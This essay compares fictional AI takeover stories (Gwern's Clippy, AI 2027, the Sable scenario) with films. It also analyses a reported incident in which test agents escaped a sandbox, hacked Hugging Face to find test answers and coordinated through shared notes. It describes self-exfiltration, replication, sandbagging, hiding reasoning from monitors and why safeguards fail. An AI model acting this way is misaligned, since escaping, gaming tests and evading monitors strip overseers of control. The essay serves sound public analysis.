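The earliest of the four, Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014), is a short popular book about the dangers of advanced AI. It opens with a comic scene, "Terminator versus the AI", which pits a robot against a software AI. Skynet has sent another Terminator back in time, this time to destroy a program on a small laptop in a university IT department, where the "high-security entrance" is propped open with a fire extinguisher. The Terminator considers the trip a waste of time, but its programming won't let it say so. To maintain its image, it has machine-gunned everything except the laptop. The program persuades it to plug in a network cable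 before shooting. Moments later, the program is online and wrecking the project that would have become Skynet.

Armstrong was a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to IEET, a think tank that reprinted the opening, he wrote the book at the request of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of superintelligent AI. The scene illustrates his argument. In a passage collected on Goodreads under *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, he writes that the Terminator scares people because it resembles the lions and bears their ancestors feared. He calls the robot "an armed and armored bear" and says the thing to fear is intelligence. Armstrong's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* (2014) adds that chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand, while a few extra neurons have given humans industry and a population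 of billions.

The contest is a little unfair to the films, where Skynet is also clever and the T-800 only carries out its orders. But the robot helps Armstrong tell the story, because it gives the program someone to talk to and threatens it with a gun. The other three stories have no such character.

### The takeovers in outline

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, began as a reply to a LessWrong thread. Gwern wanted to imagine a "hard takeoff" involving only kinds of AI that researchers already understood. In a hard takeoff, an AI goes from ordinary to unstoppable within hours or days.

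A researcher at MoogleBook, a technology giant, needs more error bars for his paper because a reviewer complained. He starts another run of HQU, an experiment in which programs evolve by earning rewards on a huge variety of tasks, and goes out drinking. The run is small enough to fall outside an international agreement that would have required a month's notice and an ethics board's approval.

During the night HQU works out that it is an agent in a world and that its reward is just another piece of software. It also reads an old web page about an evil AI named Clippy, which behaves well until it is strong enough to pursue a goal such as making endless paperclips. HQU gives itself a 0.001% chance of being Clippy. Clippy could seize the computers that set its score and give itself an enormous reward, so HQU decides that the chance is worth acting on. It starts to do what Clippy would do, and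 then counts its own behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy.

The name Clippy, like the title, comes from the cartoon paperclip that used to pop up in Microsoft Office and offer help. In the story, fiction about a bad AI helps to produce one. At least one reader on LessWrong took up the idea and posted a long comment apparently addressed to future AIs in training. The reader tells them that they are much more likely to be CelestAI, a program from *My Little Pony* fan fiction that tries to satisfy human values, than Clippy.

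HQU copies itself out of the company through a badly written website, and from then on Gwern's narrator calls it Clippy. Its makers haven't noticed, but Clippy cannot tell, so it moves fast instead of hiding. It drains a cryptocurrency, rents computers with the money and takes over about a billion more through a flaw in the Linux operating system. By the time governments shut down large parts of the internet, Clippy has trained a far more capable successor, which kills people with swarms of tiny machines. The story ends with the launch of Earth's remaining long-range missiles, after Clippy starts to worry about what might be out among the stars.

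*AI 2027* (April 2025) is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean to forecast how the next few years might go. A fictional company, OpenBrain, gives its AI the computers it needs, so the AI doesn't have to break out. OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research, and each generation helps build the next. By autumn 2027, a system called Agent-4 does most of this research. Employees then find signs that it is working against them, and someone tells the press. A committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only months behind.

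The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the government comes to depend on it. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and the company builds a safer system whose reasoning people can read.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, put their story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues for the claim in its title. A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, for sixteen hours on a set of mathematics problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved when the book came out. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide to what a later video version changed, quotes the passage in which Sable could prove the hypothesis but doesn't, to avoid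 attention. Instead, it solves a few easier problems in a way that will steer its next round of training. Sable later gets its weights out of Galvanic and builds a narrower, obedient version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. A pandemic follows in several waves, and the survivors rely more and more on AI to replace the people they have lost. Eventually Sable no longer needs humans.

### Telling a story about a program

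A program copying a file gives a writer little movement to describe, so Gwern mainly uses the passage of time instead. The headings run from "1 Second" through a minute, an hour and a day to "1 Week", which has a subheading for each day, and then to a month, a year, a decade and a century. The first few sections cover one dull experiment. By Sunday of the first week, Clippy is spending fifty million dollars an hour. Gwern leaves the last three headings without text to show that nobody is left.

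*AI 2027* uses calendar dates, starting only months after its publication, so that its first readers could check the forecast as they lived through it. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately slowed their story down because they thought readers would find a faster one less plausible. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped almost directly to superintelligence, a version they consider entirely plausible. They also worried that readers would not believe a story that was too strange. They suggest that nobody would have believed it if Galvanic had launched a pornographic anime companion and won a Defense Department contract while its best chatbot was still calling itself Hitler, and they point out that all of this happened to Elon Musk's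 company xAI and its chatbot Grok.

Another technique is to make the story look like a report, which helps make it believable, as a convincing actor does in a film. *AI 2027* has footnotes and research supplements. Gwern's story has a bibliography and an annotated version full of links to machine-learning papers. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the companion page to the Sable video, has a list headed "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?" that matches parts of the plot with published research, such as experiments on models that resist being switched off.

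In a LessWrong comment on Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, one reader said the story's links had produced "mild existential terror". Another called the links a Gish gallop, the debating trick of burying opponents under more arguments than they can answer. A third replied that the term applies to many separate arguments, whereas the story's links support the steps of a single one.

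One of the links concerns MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind. Gwern cites it in a passage about an AI learning to search through possible future moves inside its own network. A reader objected that MuZero's programmers had built the search in by hand. Another answered that the network learns to predict the results of that search, so it might learn some of the ability to search. The first reader was not satisfied, because this showed only what the training aimed for. Someone who had read many of the cited papers still couldn't work out how HQU was put together. If readers like these get lost or disagree, most others will have to take the links on trust, and the story will seem to have more support than they can check.

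Prose also allows a writer to show the AI's reasoning, which no human character can see. Clippy's reasoning is often funny. It decides that nobody has detected it, almost certainly, since it still exists, but that it can't be completely sure and the reward is enormous, so it had better take over the world quickly. It reasons the same way at the end, when it considers the stars. Gwern also anticipates readers who object that a program cannot really think. The narrator solemnly agrees with them that Clippy only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", then adds that the deaths are real.

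Sable is harder to write because it mostly doesn't think in words, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to translate its thoughts. It reasons in "neuralese", strings of vectors with 16,384 numbers in each, and produces more than a trillion vectors in its sixteen hours of work. They calculate that if each vector equaled one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all.

AI in Context, which had forty minutes for both the story and the book's main arguments, dropped neuralese. In its video, Sable reasons in tokens, as today's language models do. The video also turns Sable into many separate copies, while in the book it is a single mind that performs better the more machines it runs on, like a huge number of brains with shared memories. Sable retrains its own weights directly in the video, while in the book it arranges its thoughts so that Galvanic's training will strengthen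 the ones it wants to keep.

The video's makers wanted to keep things simple and stay closer to existing AI. They say they aren't criticizing the book's realism, and that more capable versions of current technology might be dangerous enough. An AI that thinks in sentences must also be far easier to put on screen. But the video leaves out a good plot point from the book. Galvanic has half a dozen clever safeguards against escape, all of which worked on earlier models. Sable's thoughts about how to think gradually develop into something like a new language, with different concepts as well as different words, and a safeguard that should have raised the alarm fails to do so.

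Gwern adds a human point of view in bracketed passages about the researcher who started the disaster. The researcher wakes in the night afraid that he has made a mistake in the settings, or perhaps a typo in the bibliography, and goes back to sleep. On Sunday he learns that his cryptocurrency is worthless because a hacker drained it, but a conference has accepted his paper. On Monday he means to follow up on loose ends from the paper but instead gets into a furious online argument about whether the United States should intervene in Portugal. He doesn't know that Clippy's accounts are making people angry that day, and he never finds out what he did. His small worries also support Gwern's point that somebody in a hurry can cause such a disaster without being a mad scientist.

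### What these stories give up

Clippy pursues only a higher score. The people around it have job titles instead of names. Readers remember HAL partly because it seems proud and later frightened, but Clippy has no such feelings. Commenters on LessWrong most admired the slow shift from the name "HQU" to "Clippy", which one reader found "delightfully chilling".

Armstrong would probably accept the loss. In *Smarter Than Us* he expects real AIs to be much more inhuman than anything in fiction, and if he is right, a villain with recognisable moods would mislead readers about the danger. That is a reasonable defence of Clippy as a warning, but it doesn't make Clippy a more enjoyable character. Harms avoids the problem in *Crystal Society* by having several minds with different desires quarrel over one robot.

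The stories also have little suspense about who will win. In *2001*, by contrast, HAL and Bowman can each kill the other. Clippy's only serious opponent, a government AI called LevAIthan, is gone within hours of being activated. Yudkowsky and Soares announce their ending on the cover. Readers may still feel dread as the AI gets stronger. *AI 2027* comes closest to a conventional drama because its two endings depend on the committee's choice.

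### One AI far ahead, and defenders who fail

A critic on LessWrong rebutted Gwern's story line by line, mainly complaining that Clippy seems to be the only clever thing in its world. The critic argued that if an all-purpose AI could find a fatal flaw in a cryptocurrency worth billions, programs built for that job would have found it years earlier. Criminals have already taken the computers that are easy to hack. Many people and machines are already used to look for flaws in Linux, so one that opens up a billion devices is implausible. A company renting out millions of dollars' worth of chips would ask for documents and a meeting in person.

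Other readers replied that an AI could set up a company and hire people to go to the meetings, and the critic admitted that the objection about meetings was the weakest. Readers also replied that flaws can stay open for years because the people who find them sell them to intelligence agencies instead of reporting them. One reader pointed out that GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, had set records on many language tasks, beating specialised programs designed for them. The same reader agreed that it was somewhat implausible for a single engineer to train something like Clippy in a world without many comparable systems, unless regulation had held the others back.

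Gwern's world does have such regulation, and it also has LevAIthan, which is about a hundred times HQU's size. Its builders were worried about safety, so they assembled it from many smaller models, each less capable than a human, and made them communicate in ways that people can read and check. LevAIthan recognises the danger on Monday and tells the managers to push the big red button. The managers aren't authorised to do that, but they can check for a false alarm, so they run the whole process again. The process is slow because people have to read what LevAIthan writes, and Clippy destroys LevAIthan before the check is finished.

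This is a decent answer to the question of where the other AIs are, but it covers only one of them. The critic expected thousands or millions of capable AIs, with attackers and defenders constantly learning from each other, so that no single program could get far ahead. Another reader doubted that numbers alone would protect anyone. Companies that compete with each other still cooperate on national defence, and competing AIs might likewise cooperate against humans. People could lose no matter which AI won, unless some of the AIs cared whether the air stayed breathable.

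The critic is less persuasive about Clippy's first escape than about the takeover that follows. The escape requires only one badly made website, and many exist, but Clippy must then succeed repeatedly within about a week against banks, cloud companies, security researchers and several governments. A common defence is that an AI blocked on one route could try another. Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have. That is a fair point about AI, but it makes the stories very hard to argue with, because refuting any one step doesn't refute the conclusion. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is one of the critiques of the book that 80,000 Hours links to.

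Some of the steps can be checked. The same page links to Anthropic's account of disrupting what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. That campaign makes Clippy's hacking more believable than it was in 2022. But people were behind it and a defender caught it, so it doesn't show whether defenders can keep up with an AI acting for itself.

The other two stories have more competent defenders than MoogleBook, whose alarms are set to go off only for much larger thefts of data. Galvanic tests its safeguards carefully, but on AIs that don't yet think the way Sable will. OpenBrain's staff catch Agent-4, and their warning works in one ending. In the other, the committee knows about the danger but goes ahead because it fears losing a race. That ending doesn't require anyone to miss an obvious break-in, though critics can dispute how likely the committee's decision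 is.

### Where the robots are

Robots appear in these stories, usually late and as tools. Clippy has money, a billion computers and many fake accounts before it uses any machine that moves. On Monday it hijacks drones and sends them to LevAIthan's laboratory, where they set off the building's emergency system, which cuts the computer's cables with explosives. No scene features a humanoid robot, and Gwern mentions robot bodies only in passing, as something Clippy's successor can learn to use after a few seconds of practice.

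In *AI 2027*, large numbers of robots appear only after AIs have designed them and taken charge of the factories. In the bad ending, drones hunt down survivors after biological weapons have killed most people. Sable's robots fill jobs that the pandemic has left empty.

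## Escape by walking out and escape by copying

Clippy and Sable have to escape the companies that made them before they can do much harm. So does Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), but her escape is very different because she has to take her body with her.

Ava lives in a few glass-walled rooms in the remote house of its builder, the technology tycoon Nathan. Cameras cover the rooms, and the doors open only for the right keycard. Caleb, a young programmer whom Ava has persuaded to help, changes the security system so that a power cut unlocks the doors. When Ava walks out, Nathan spots it on a monitor and knocks off part of its arm with a metal bar, but Ava and another robot stab him to death. Ava then takes a new arm and some skin from older robots, puts on a dress, leaves Caleb locked in the house and boards the helicopter that came to fetch him.

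Anyone who visits the house afterwards will find Ava's rooms empty. The pilot knows what she looked like and where the flight ended, so searchers would know where to start.

Nathan has already told Caleb that he plans to download Ava's mind and rework it for the next model, erasing its memories in the process. Ava's mind is therefore data, like Clippy's, and could in principle leave the house as a file. The film never explores this possibility, and escape only means getting Ava's body out of the house.

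In Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, HQU, the program that becomes Clippy, escapes by copying its weights to a stranger's cloud computer. The stranger won't notice, and although the file is 50 terabytes, the alarms that should catch data leaving the company don't go off. One training episode runs oddly long and ends with a score of zero, when HQU's scores are usually near perfect. Gwern remarks that an auditor would have noticed this, but the company doesn't have one. The researcher is asleep, and when he gets to work, HQU's original weights will still be where he left them.

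### What counts as self-exfiltration

AI safety researchers call what HQU does self-exfiltration, which means that an AI copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. "Exfiltration" is the computer security term for getting data out of a network without permission. An AI has exfiltrated itself if a copy it made could still run elsewhere after its developer switched off every computer the developer owns or rents.

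Three other events sound similar, and news reports and films often run them together.

| Event | Who does it? | Do the weights leave the developer's control? | Would switching off the developer's computers stop the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration | The AI | Yes | No |
| Sandbox escape | The AI | Not necessarily | Yes, if the weights stayed |
| Theft of the weights | People | Yes | No |
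| Misbehaviour on the developer's own computers | The AI | No | Yes |

A sandbox is a closed test environment, usually a simulated computer with little or no connection to anything else. An AI escapes it by acting outside it, whether or not its weights move to another computer. If the weights stay put, the AI can still do a lot of damage through an outside connection, but people know where it is running.

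People can steal an AI that has no ambition or ability to escape. A spy or dishonest employee copies the file, then decides whether to run it and what to ask of it. The developer loses as much as in a self-exfiltration, and many of the same defences apply. The two can overlap, since an AI might persuade an employee to carry the file out.

Misbehaviour on the developer's own computers may be the most serious of the four in the long run, though it makes the dullest escape story. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* has no reason to leave OpenBrain, where it has more compute than it could rent elsewhere.

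The last column of the table holds only if somebody can still reach the switch and wants to use it. An AI that controls the building's systems, or that the company depends on, could be hard to stop even if it never escapes.

Self-exfiltration also matters only while a model's weights are secret. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These models have nothing to escape from, because thousands of people may already have copies.

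### What copying changes

After Ava walks out in *Ex Machina*, a guard who checks her rooms even a week later can see that she has gone. When a software AI escapes by copying itself, the original is unchanged and may even be running, so checking that it is still there doesn't reveal the escape. Someone has to notice the copying while it happens, or find a record of it later and understand what the record means.

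An AI that escapes by copying itself also leaves pursuers little to chase. A fugitive robot has to travel from the house to the city, and people can block roads or show its picture to drivers. A copy arrives at an address on a network. Investigators may be able to trace it through connection records and bills, but it can keep working while they do.

Catching Ava would end the escape. When an AI escapes by copying itself, stopping it depends on how soon the developer acts. In the first hours of Gwern's story, there is one escaped copy on one machine, and deleting it would undo the escape. Once there are several, deleting one leaves the rest, and the developer can't be sure how many there are. Destroying the original doesn't remove any of them. A bank can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI's weights.

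The uncertainty affects the AI too. Ava meets Nathan in the corridor and knows who has found out. Clippy can't see back into the company it left, so it rushes in case someone has noticed its escape. If nobody has, its best plan is to keep quiet for years, even decades, but if somebody has, keeping quiet is fatal because a single attack would destroy its only instance.

Gwern calls the rush the biggest mistake Clippy ever makes, and a rough calculation may help explain why. If hiding works nine times out of ten when nobody has noticed Clippy and never when somebody has, while rushing works half the time either way, then hiding is more likely to work unless the chance of having been noticed is above about 44%. Clippy thinks that chance is tiny, and its enormous reward would be just as large if it waited. Gwern adds that any rational being in Clippy's position would arguably do the same. That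 seems too generous, unless the AI cares a lot about getting its reward soon or expects a rival to get there first.

An escaped AI would not necessarily give itself away. A more careful Clippy would have stayed quiet, at least until it had enough copies to survive losing a few.

### Fifty terabytes

Ava can walk through a doorway in a second or two. Copying a file takes longer, and the time depends on the file's size and the connection's speed. Fifty terabytes is 400 trillion bits, which takes about 11 hours to copy at 10 gigabits a second and about 4.6 days at 1 gigabit a second.

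These figures fit the story's timeline a little awkwardly. HQU has its breakthrough at three in the morning, and the researcher is still asleep when the copying ends. Even if HQU started at once and he slept until ten, the connection would have to carry almost 16 gigabits a second continuously. Large data centres have connections that fast, so the scene is possible. But at 1 gigabit a second, HQU would still have been copying on the Monday when Clippy sends drones to destroy LevAIthan.

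The table gives times for three files. The smallest is a file that OpenAI's models took in the incident described below, and the middle one is a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each.

| File | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 731 megabytes, a private test file | 1 minute | 6 seconds | Under 1 second |
| 2 terabytes, a trillion weights | 1.9 days | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
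| 50 terabytes, Clippy | 46 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours |

A slow connection can help contain a software AI, much as thick walls help contain a robot in a story. A developer can limit and monitor how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Most of what a chatbot sends to its users is text. At 3,000 characters a page, 50 terabytes is about 17 billion pages, so a copy that size should be very easy to notice leaving a network that otherwise sends out only answers. The slow transfer also gives people time to stop it. If someone cuts off an eleven-hour transfer after nine hours, the AI is left with an incomplete file, which probably won't run.

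MoogleBook gets no benefit from any of this because, in Gwern's story, it moves so much data that its researchers consider 50 terabytes trivial. The size of the file helps only if the company keeps its normal traffic low or knows what that traffic looks like. It also helps less when engineers shrink the file, as they often do, by storing the model's weights with fewer digits. A version a quarter of the size would be somewhat less accurate but could be copied out in a quarter of the time.

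A limit on outgoing data has a more basic weakness, shown in the table's top row. It can hold back the AI's weights but not messages, passwords or stolen documents, which are tiny by comparison and can be enough for the AI to act outside its sandbox.

### The Hugging Face incident

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets online, including many of the published weights that people download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a break-in that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents gained access to some internal datasets and several of the passwords and digital keys that the company's services use. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used.

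On 21 July, OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, said the intruders were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold to customers, and an unreleased research model. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

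On the available evidence, the incident was a sandbox escape and not a self-exfiltration. Neither company lists model weights among the things the agents took. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August details what they did take, including credentials, private code and private test data, down to a 16-megabyte archive about a three-millionth of Clippy's size. OpenAI never states outright that no weights left, but it had outside security firms check its findings, and it is very unlikely that the report would mention an archive that small and omit a stolen copy of an unreleased model.

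The models kept running on OpenAI's computers while the relay for their orders moved around. Hugging Face's first notice called this "self-migrating command-and-control", which could sound like an AI moving from machine to machine, but command-and-control is the relay through which an attacker sends orders to computers it has broken into.

That made it possible to stop them. OpenAI shut down the test, locked away the research model's weights and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of that model. These steps would not have affected a copy on someone else's machine. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also left behind key material, which another unreleased model found in a separate test on 19 July and used to give itself administrator privileges.

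The agents also had no obvious reason to copy themselves. Ava wants to get out, and Clippy wants to be beyond anyone's reach. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and the computers they were already on were adequate for that. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and almost all of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents were supposed to work alone, but they had found a place to leave each other notes, so there was no single fugitive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that called themselves a "swarm", but also agents of the same design that read the notes and refused to join in. One of those that refused described breaking into Hugging Face as "clearly unethical".

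Like MoogleBook, OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening, but for different reasons, since its alarms worked. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services, and the security team rebuilt it and let testing resume. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. The investigation that led OpenAI to Hugging Face started only after another alert on 19 July.

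All that time, the models were where they were supposed to be. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among files its own agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same break-in.

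The plot of Gwern's story depends on a company having no auditors. At OpenAI, people looked at the evidence but took it for normal test behavior. This is a more believable way to miss an escape, but less comforting because better alarms alone wouldn't fix it. OpenAI now says it will pause an activity if staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. It is also adding checks on the volume of data leaving its research network and further restricting access to its weights.

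Headlines used the word "rogue", but the computer security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not really been running amok. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that such reassurance is misplaced, because people worried about AI have for years been describing an AI that pursues the goal it was given by means its makers never intended. Woodward is right that nothing suggests a rebellion, but Alexander's argument is stronger, because OpenAI lost control of the agents whether or not they were rebelling.

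Alexander also cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to avoid human control. By that standard the incident was only misbehaviour. The distinction is useful, but it groups an AI that broke into another company with one that cheats quietly inside its own test. Alexander asks whether the model would have resisted being switched off if that had kept it from getting a good score, and nobody has shown that it would. An AI that did resist would have a motive to copy itself, which these agents seem to have lacked.

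Several people compared the incident to science fiction. The programmer Simon Willison titled his account *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, and a reporter for Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's longer report to a "Sci-Fi novel". One reader commented under Hugging Face's notice that it was literally the plot of *Terminator 2*, and another replied that it was *Terminator 3*. *Terminator 3* is the better comparison because its Skynet has no central core, but OpenAI knew which computers its models were running on and could turn them off.

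## One robot, many copies, and the computers they need

An AI that has reached one outside computer can use it to start more instances of itself, which AI safety researchers call replication. The first fictional robots, in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, cannot make more of themselves, so they face extinction after their revolt succeeds. In the play's epilogue, in the English version that the journal *Blackbird* published in 2022, the robots have dug up a billion tons of coal in one year and kept nine million spindles running day and night, and they have no room left for everything they have made. But when they try to make robots, the machines turn out shapeless clods with skin that won't stick to the flesh. Eight million robots have died during the year, and one robot expects the last of them to be gone within twenty years.

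The robots can't make more of themselves because Helena, the wife of the factory's director, burned the formula before they broke in, and they then killed everyone who understood it. They spared only Alquist, a builder who works with his hands. Their leader, Radius, offers him the whole earth for the secret. When that fails, Radius agrees to let Alquist dissect him alive, but Alquist can't go through with it. *RUR*, a guide to the play on a Seton Hill University website, quotes another translation, in which a robot dreams of "a thousand steam-powered mothers" pouring out nothing but robots. Čapek finally rescues the robots with a miracle. Two of them, Primus and a robot also named Helena, fall in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

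A spare copy of the formula would have helped, but the robots would still have needed the factory, the raw materials and a lot of time. A robot population grows only as fast as somebody builds bodies. *AI 2027* estimates that a modern car factory takes most of a year to produce its own weight in cars. In the scenario's bad ending, a robot industry under superhuman management would still need about a year to double in size.

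A software AI can be copied without building a body. The file of weights serves as the formula for making it, and every full copy of the AI contains the whole file. Another instance can start as soon as the file is on suitable computers that are free. People could copy a robot's mind in the same way, but each copy would need a body before it could do a robot's work.

### Agent Smith and Samantha

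Some mainstream films feature an AI that copies itself. In *The Matrix* (1999), Agent Smith is a program that polices the simulated world in which machines keep most of humanity. In the two 2003 sequels, he has escaped the machines' control and can turn people into copies of himself by pushing his hand into their chests. In *The Matrix Reloaded*, the hero, Neo, fights a courtyard full of Smiths and eventually flies away because knocking them down achieves nothing. By the end of *The Matrix Revolutions*, Smith has taken over the whole simulated city.

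Smith is software, but he copies himself by overwriting people and other programs, not by starting new instances on idle hardware. The number of people and programs therefore limits how many Smiths there can be, as compute would for a real software AI.

Smith's ending is harder to defend. Neo, whose body is plugged into the machines' city, lets Smith overwrite him. The machines destroy that copy through the connection, and all the other Smiths burst apart with it. The film treats the copies as one character because the plot needed a last fight between two people. Copies of a program would not normally all fail together unless they depended on one connection or shared a flaw that somebody could exploit everywhere at once.

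Samantha, the AI in *Her*, multiplies less visibly, by holding thousands of conversations at once. Theodore, the film's hero, is hurt by this because he assumes that her attention is scarce, as a person's is. With enough computers, she could talk to all the others without giving him any less. The film hardly considers where those computers are. Near the end, Samantha drops out of contact, and Theodore panics. When she returns, she explains that she and the other AIs have written an upgrade that lets them run without matter, so they no longer need computers, the only thing that could have limited their number.

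### What counts as a copy

Two instances of one AI model are exact copies in the sense that they have the same weights. They soon behave differently, though, because what each one does also depends on what it has read and done since it started.

An altered copy has different weights, usually because someone has trained the model further. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Clippy makes altered copies that imitate presidents and other important people, training each on everything its target has written online. Clippy uses these copies to confuse the target's associates, and tests messages on them to find the one most likely to fool the real person.

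A distilled copy is a new, smaller model that learns to imitate a larger one's answers. It costs less to run but usually loses some ability. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sells Agent-3-mini, a distilled model that is ten times cheaper than Agent-3 and still better than the company's typical employee. Galvanic, the company in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also distils its successful models. In a passage that AI in Context quotes, instances of Sable break into Galvanic and replace the planned Sable-mini's weights with ones Sable prefers.

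An AI agent might even multiply without any weights of its own. *Personality self-replicators*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers an agent that copies only its personality to new places and keeps sending its requests to a company's commercial model. Such an agent needs very little space, but it depends on the company, which could close its accounts. The discussion predicts that the difference between these agents and those with their own weights will fade as published models improve, because agents could then run their own models.

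### Dividing up the computers

For any of these copies that runs its own model, a simple rule gives the number that can run at once:

number of instances = available compute ÷ compute per instance

An AI can therefore multiply by getting more computers or by becoming smaller. Gwern's Clippy does both. Its compressed versions are 1% less capable than the original and take up 1% of the space, so the 50-terabyte file shrinks to half a terabyte. If each of the billion devices Clippy has hijacked can spare 10 gigabytes of memory, a full-size instance needs 5,000 devices, and the billion can run 200,000 instances. A compressed instance needs only 50 devices, so the same billion can run 20 million, a hundred times as many.

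The story probably understates what compression loses, since shrinking a model a hundredfold usually removes far more than 1% of its abilities. Gwern also suggests that the compressed versions would fit on ordinary smartphones, but half a terabyte is many times a phone's working memory. The story's even smaller versions, which do a single specialized job, are more plausible.

The rule is also incomplete, because compute includes memory, processing speed and the connections between chips, and any of the three can be the limit. For example, a model split across 5,000 home computers over the internet spends much of its time waiting for messages. The rule still works for a scene on the story's fifth day, when Clippy breaks into a billionaire's secret supercomputer with 500 terabytes of memory. No more than ten full-size Clippies could fit, which is consistent with Gwern's statement that the machine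 can run only a few instances at a time.

The figures in *AI 2027* are larger, because OpenBrain owns some of the biggest data centres in the world.

| Date in the scenario | Model | Copies at work | What the scenario adds | Speed-up in algorithm research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | Equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times as fast | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | They use 6% of OpenBrain's compute | 10 times |
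| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | They think about 50 times as fast as people | About 50 times |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | 400,000 | They share one memory bank | Not given |

These are forecasts for dates still to come. In this scenario, compute limits both how many copies can run and how much they speed up research. If 6% of the compute runs 250,000 copies, all of it would run more than four million, but OpenBrain needs the rest for other work. A quarter of the compute goes to experiments that test the copies' ideas, and more goes to training. The same shortage explains why 200,000 tireless coders only quadruple the pace of research in March.

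### What copying does to a story

In *R.U.R.*, Alquist tests the robot Helena by threatening to dissect Primus. "One Primus more or less in the world—what does it matter?" he asks, and she offers to die in his place. The scene works because there is only one Primus, even though he comes from a factory that made robots by the million.

In the software stories, by contrast, losing one copy matters little to the AI. Losing an instance matters to Clippy's successor about as much as losing skin cells matters to a person. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being switched off, because OpenBrain starts and stops them all day in the course of its work. The collective does try to protect itself, much as a company does. OpenBrain's staff also begin to mean the collective, not any particular copy, when they say that Agent-4 thinks something.

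Thrillers usually end when the hero destroys the villain, but destroying one copy of a software AI achieves very little if others remain. In *The Final Reckoning*, the heroes therefore have to lure the Entity into a storage device before they can defeat it.

Copies can also share what they learn. In October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, published research on whether small AI models could spread between cheap gadgets. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which small models left notes for later copies of themselves. The success rate for setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes produced this gain without any change to the models' weights.

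Gwern's Clippy goes further and merges what its instances have learned. A billion devices that each practise for one second together provide almost 32 years of practice, but each batch of lessons takes several hours to spread around the world, however quickly the devices learn it.

The number of trained workers can also jump overnight. A country that wants 200,000 more programmers has to wait years for people to grow up and study. OpenBrain trains Agent-3 once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Companies would want this for ordinary commercial reasons, but it also means that once one copy has a dangerous skill, all of them do.

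But copies also share weaknesses. A trick that fools one instance will probably fool many others, and a mistake in the original's training appears in all of them. The people in charge can use this sameness. OpenBrain's safety team has a supervising AI give Agent-3 a problem, wipe its memory, and give it the same problem again with a different explanation of what the work is for. If the answers differ, a human is notified.

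### Would the copies work together?

In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Sable is one mind spread over 200,000 chips, so the question of whether copies will cooperate hardly comes up. In the AI in Context version, Sable runs as separate copies, and each has to find out what the others are doing and rely on messages that somebody might intercept. The plot still works, but only if the copies want to work together.

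Copies of an AI might well want to cooperate. They have the same weights, so they probably have very similar goals, and each can guess what another would do by considering what it would do itself. But copies with the same goal can still come into conflict, just as two copies of a man who wants to be king would both want the only throne. If every instance of Clippy cared only about its own score, the instances would have a reason to fight over the computer that records it. Gwern avoids this problem by treating the copies as a group, the "Clippæ", which acts as one.

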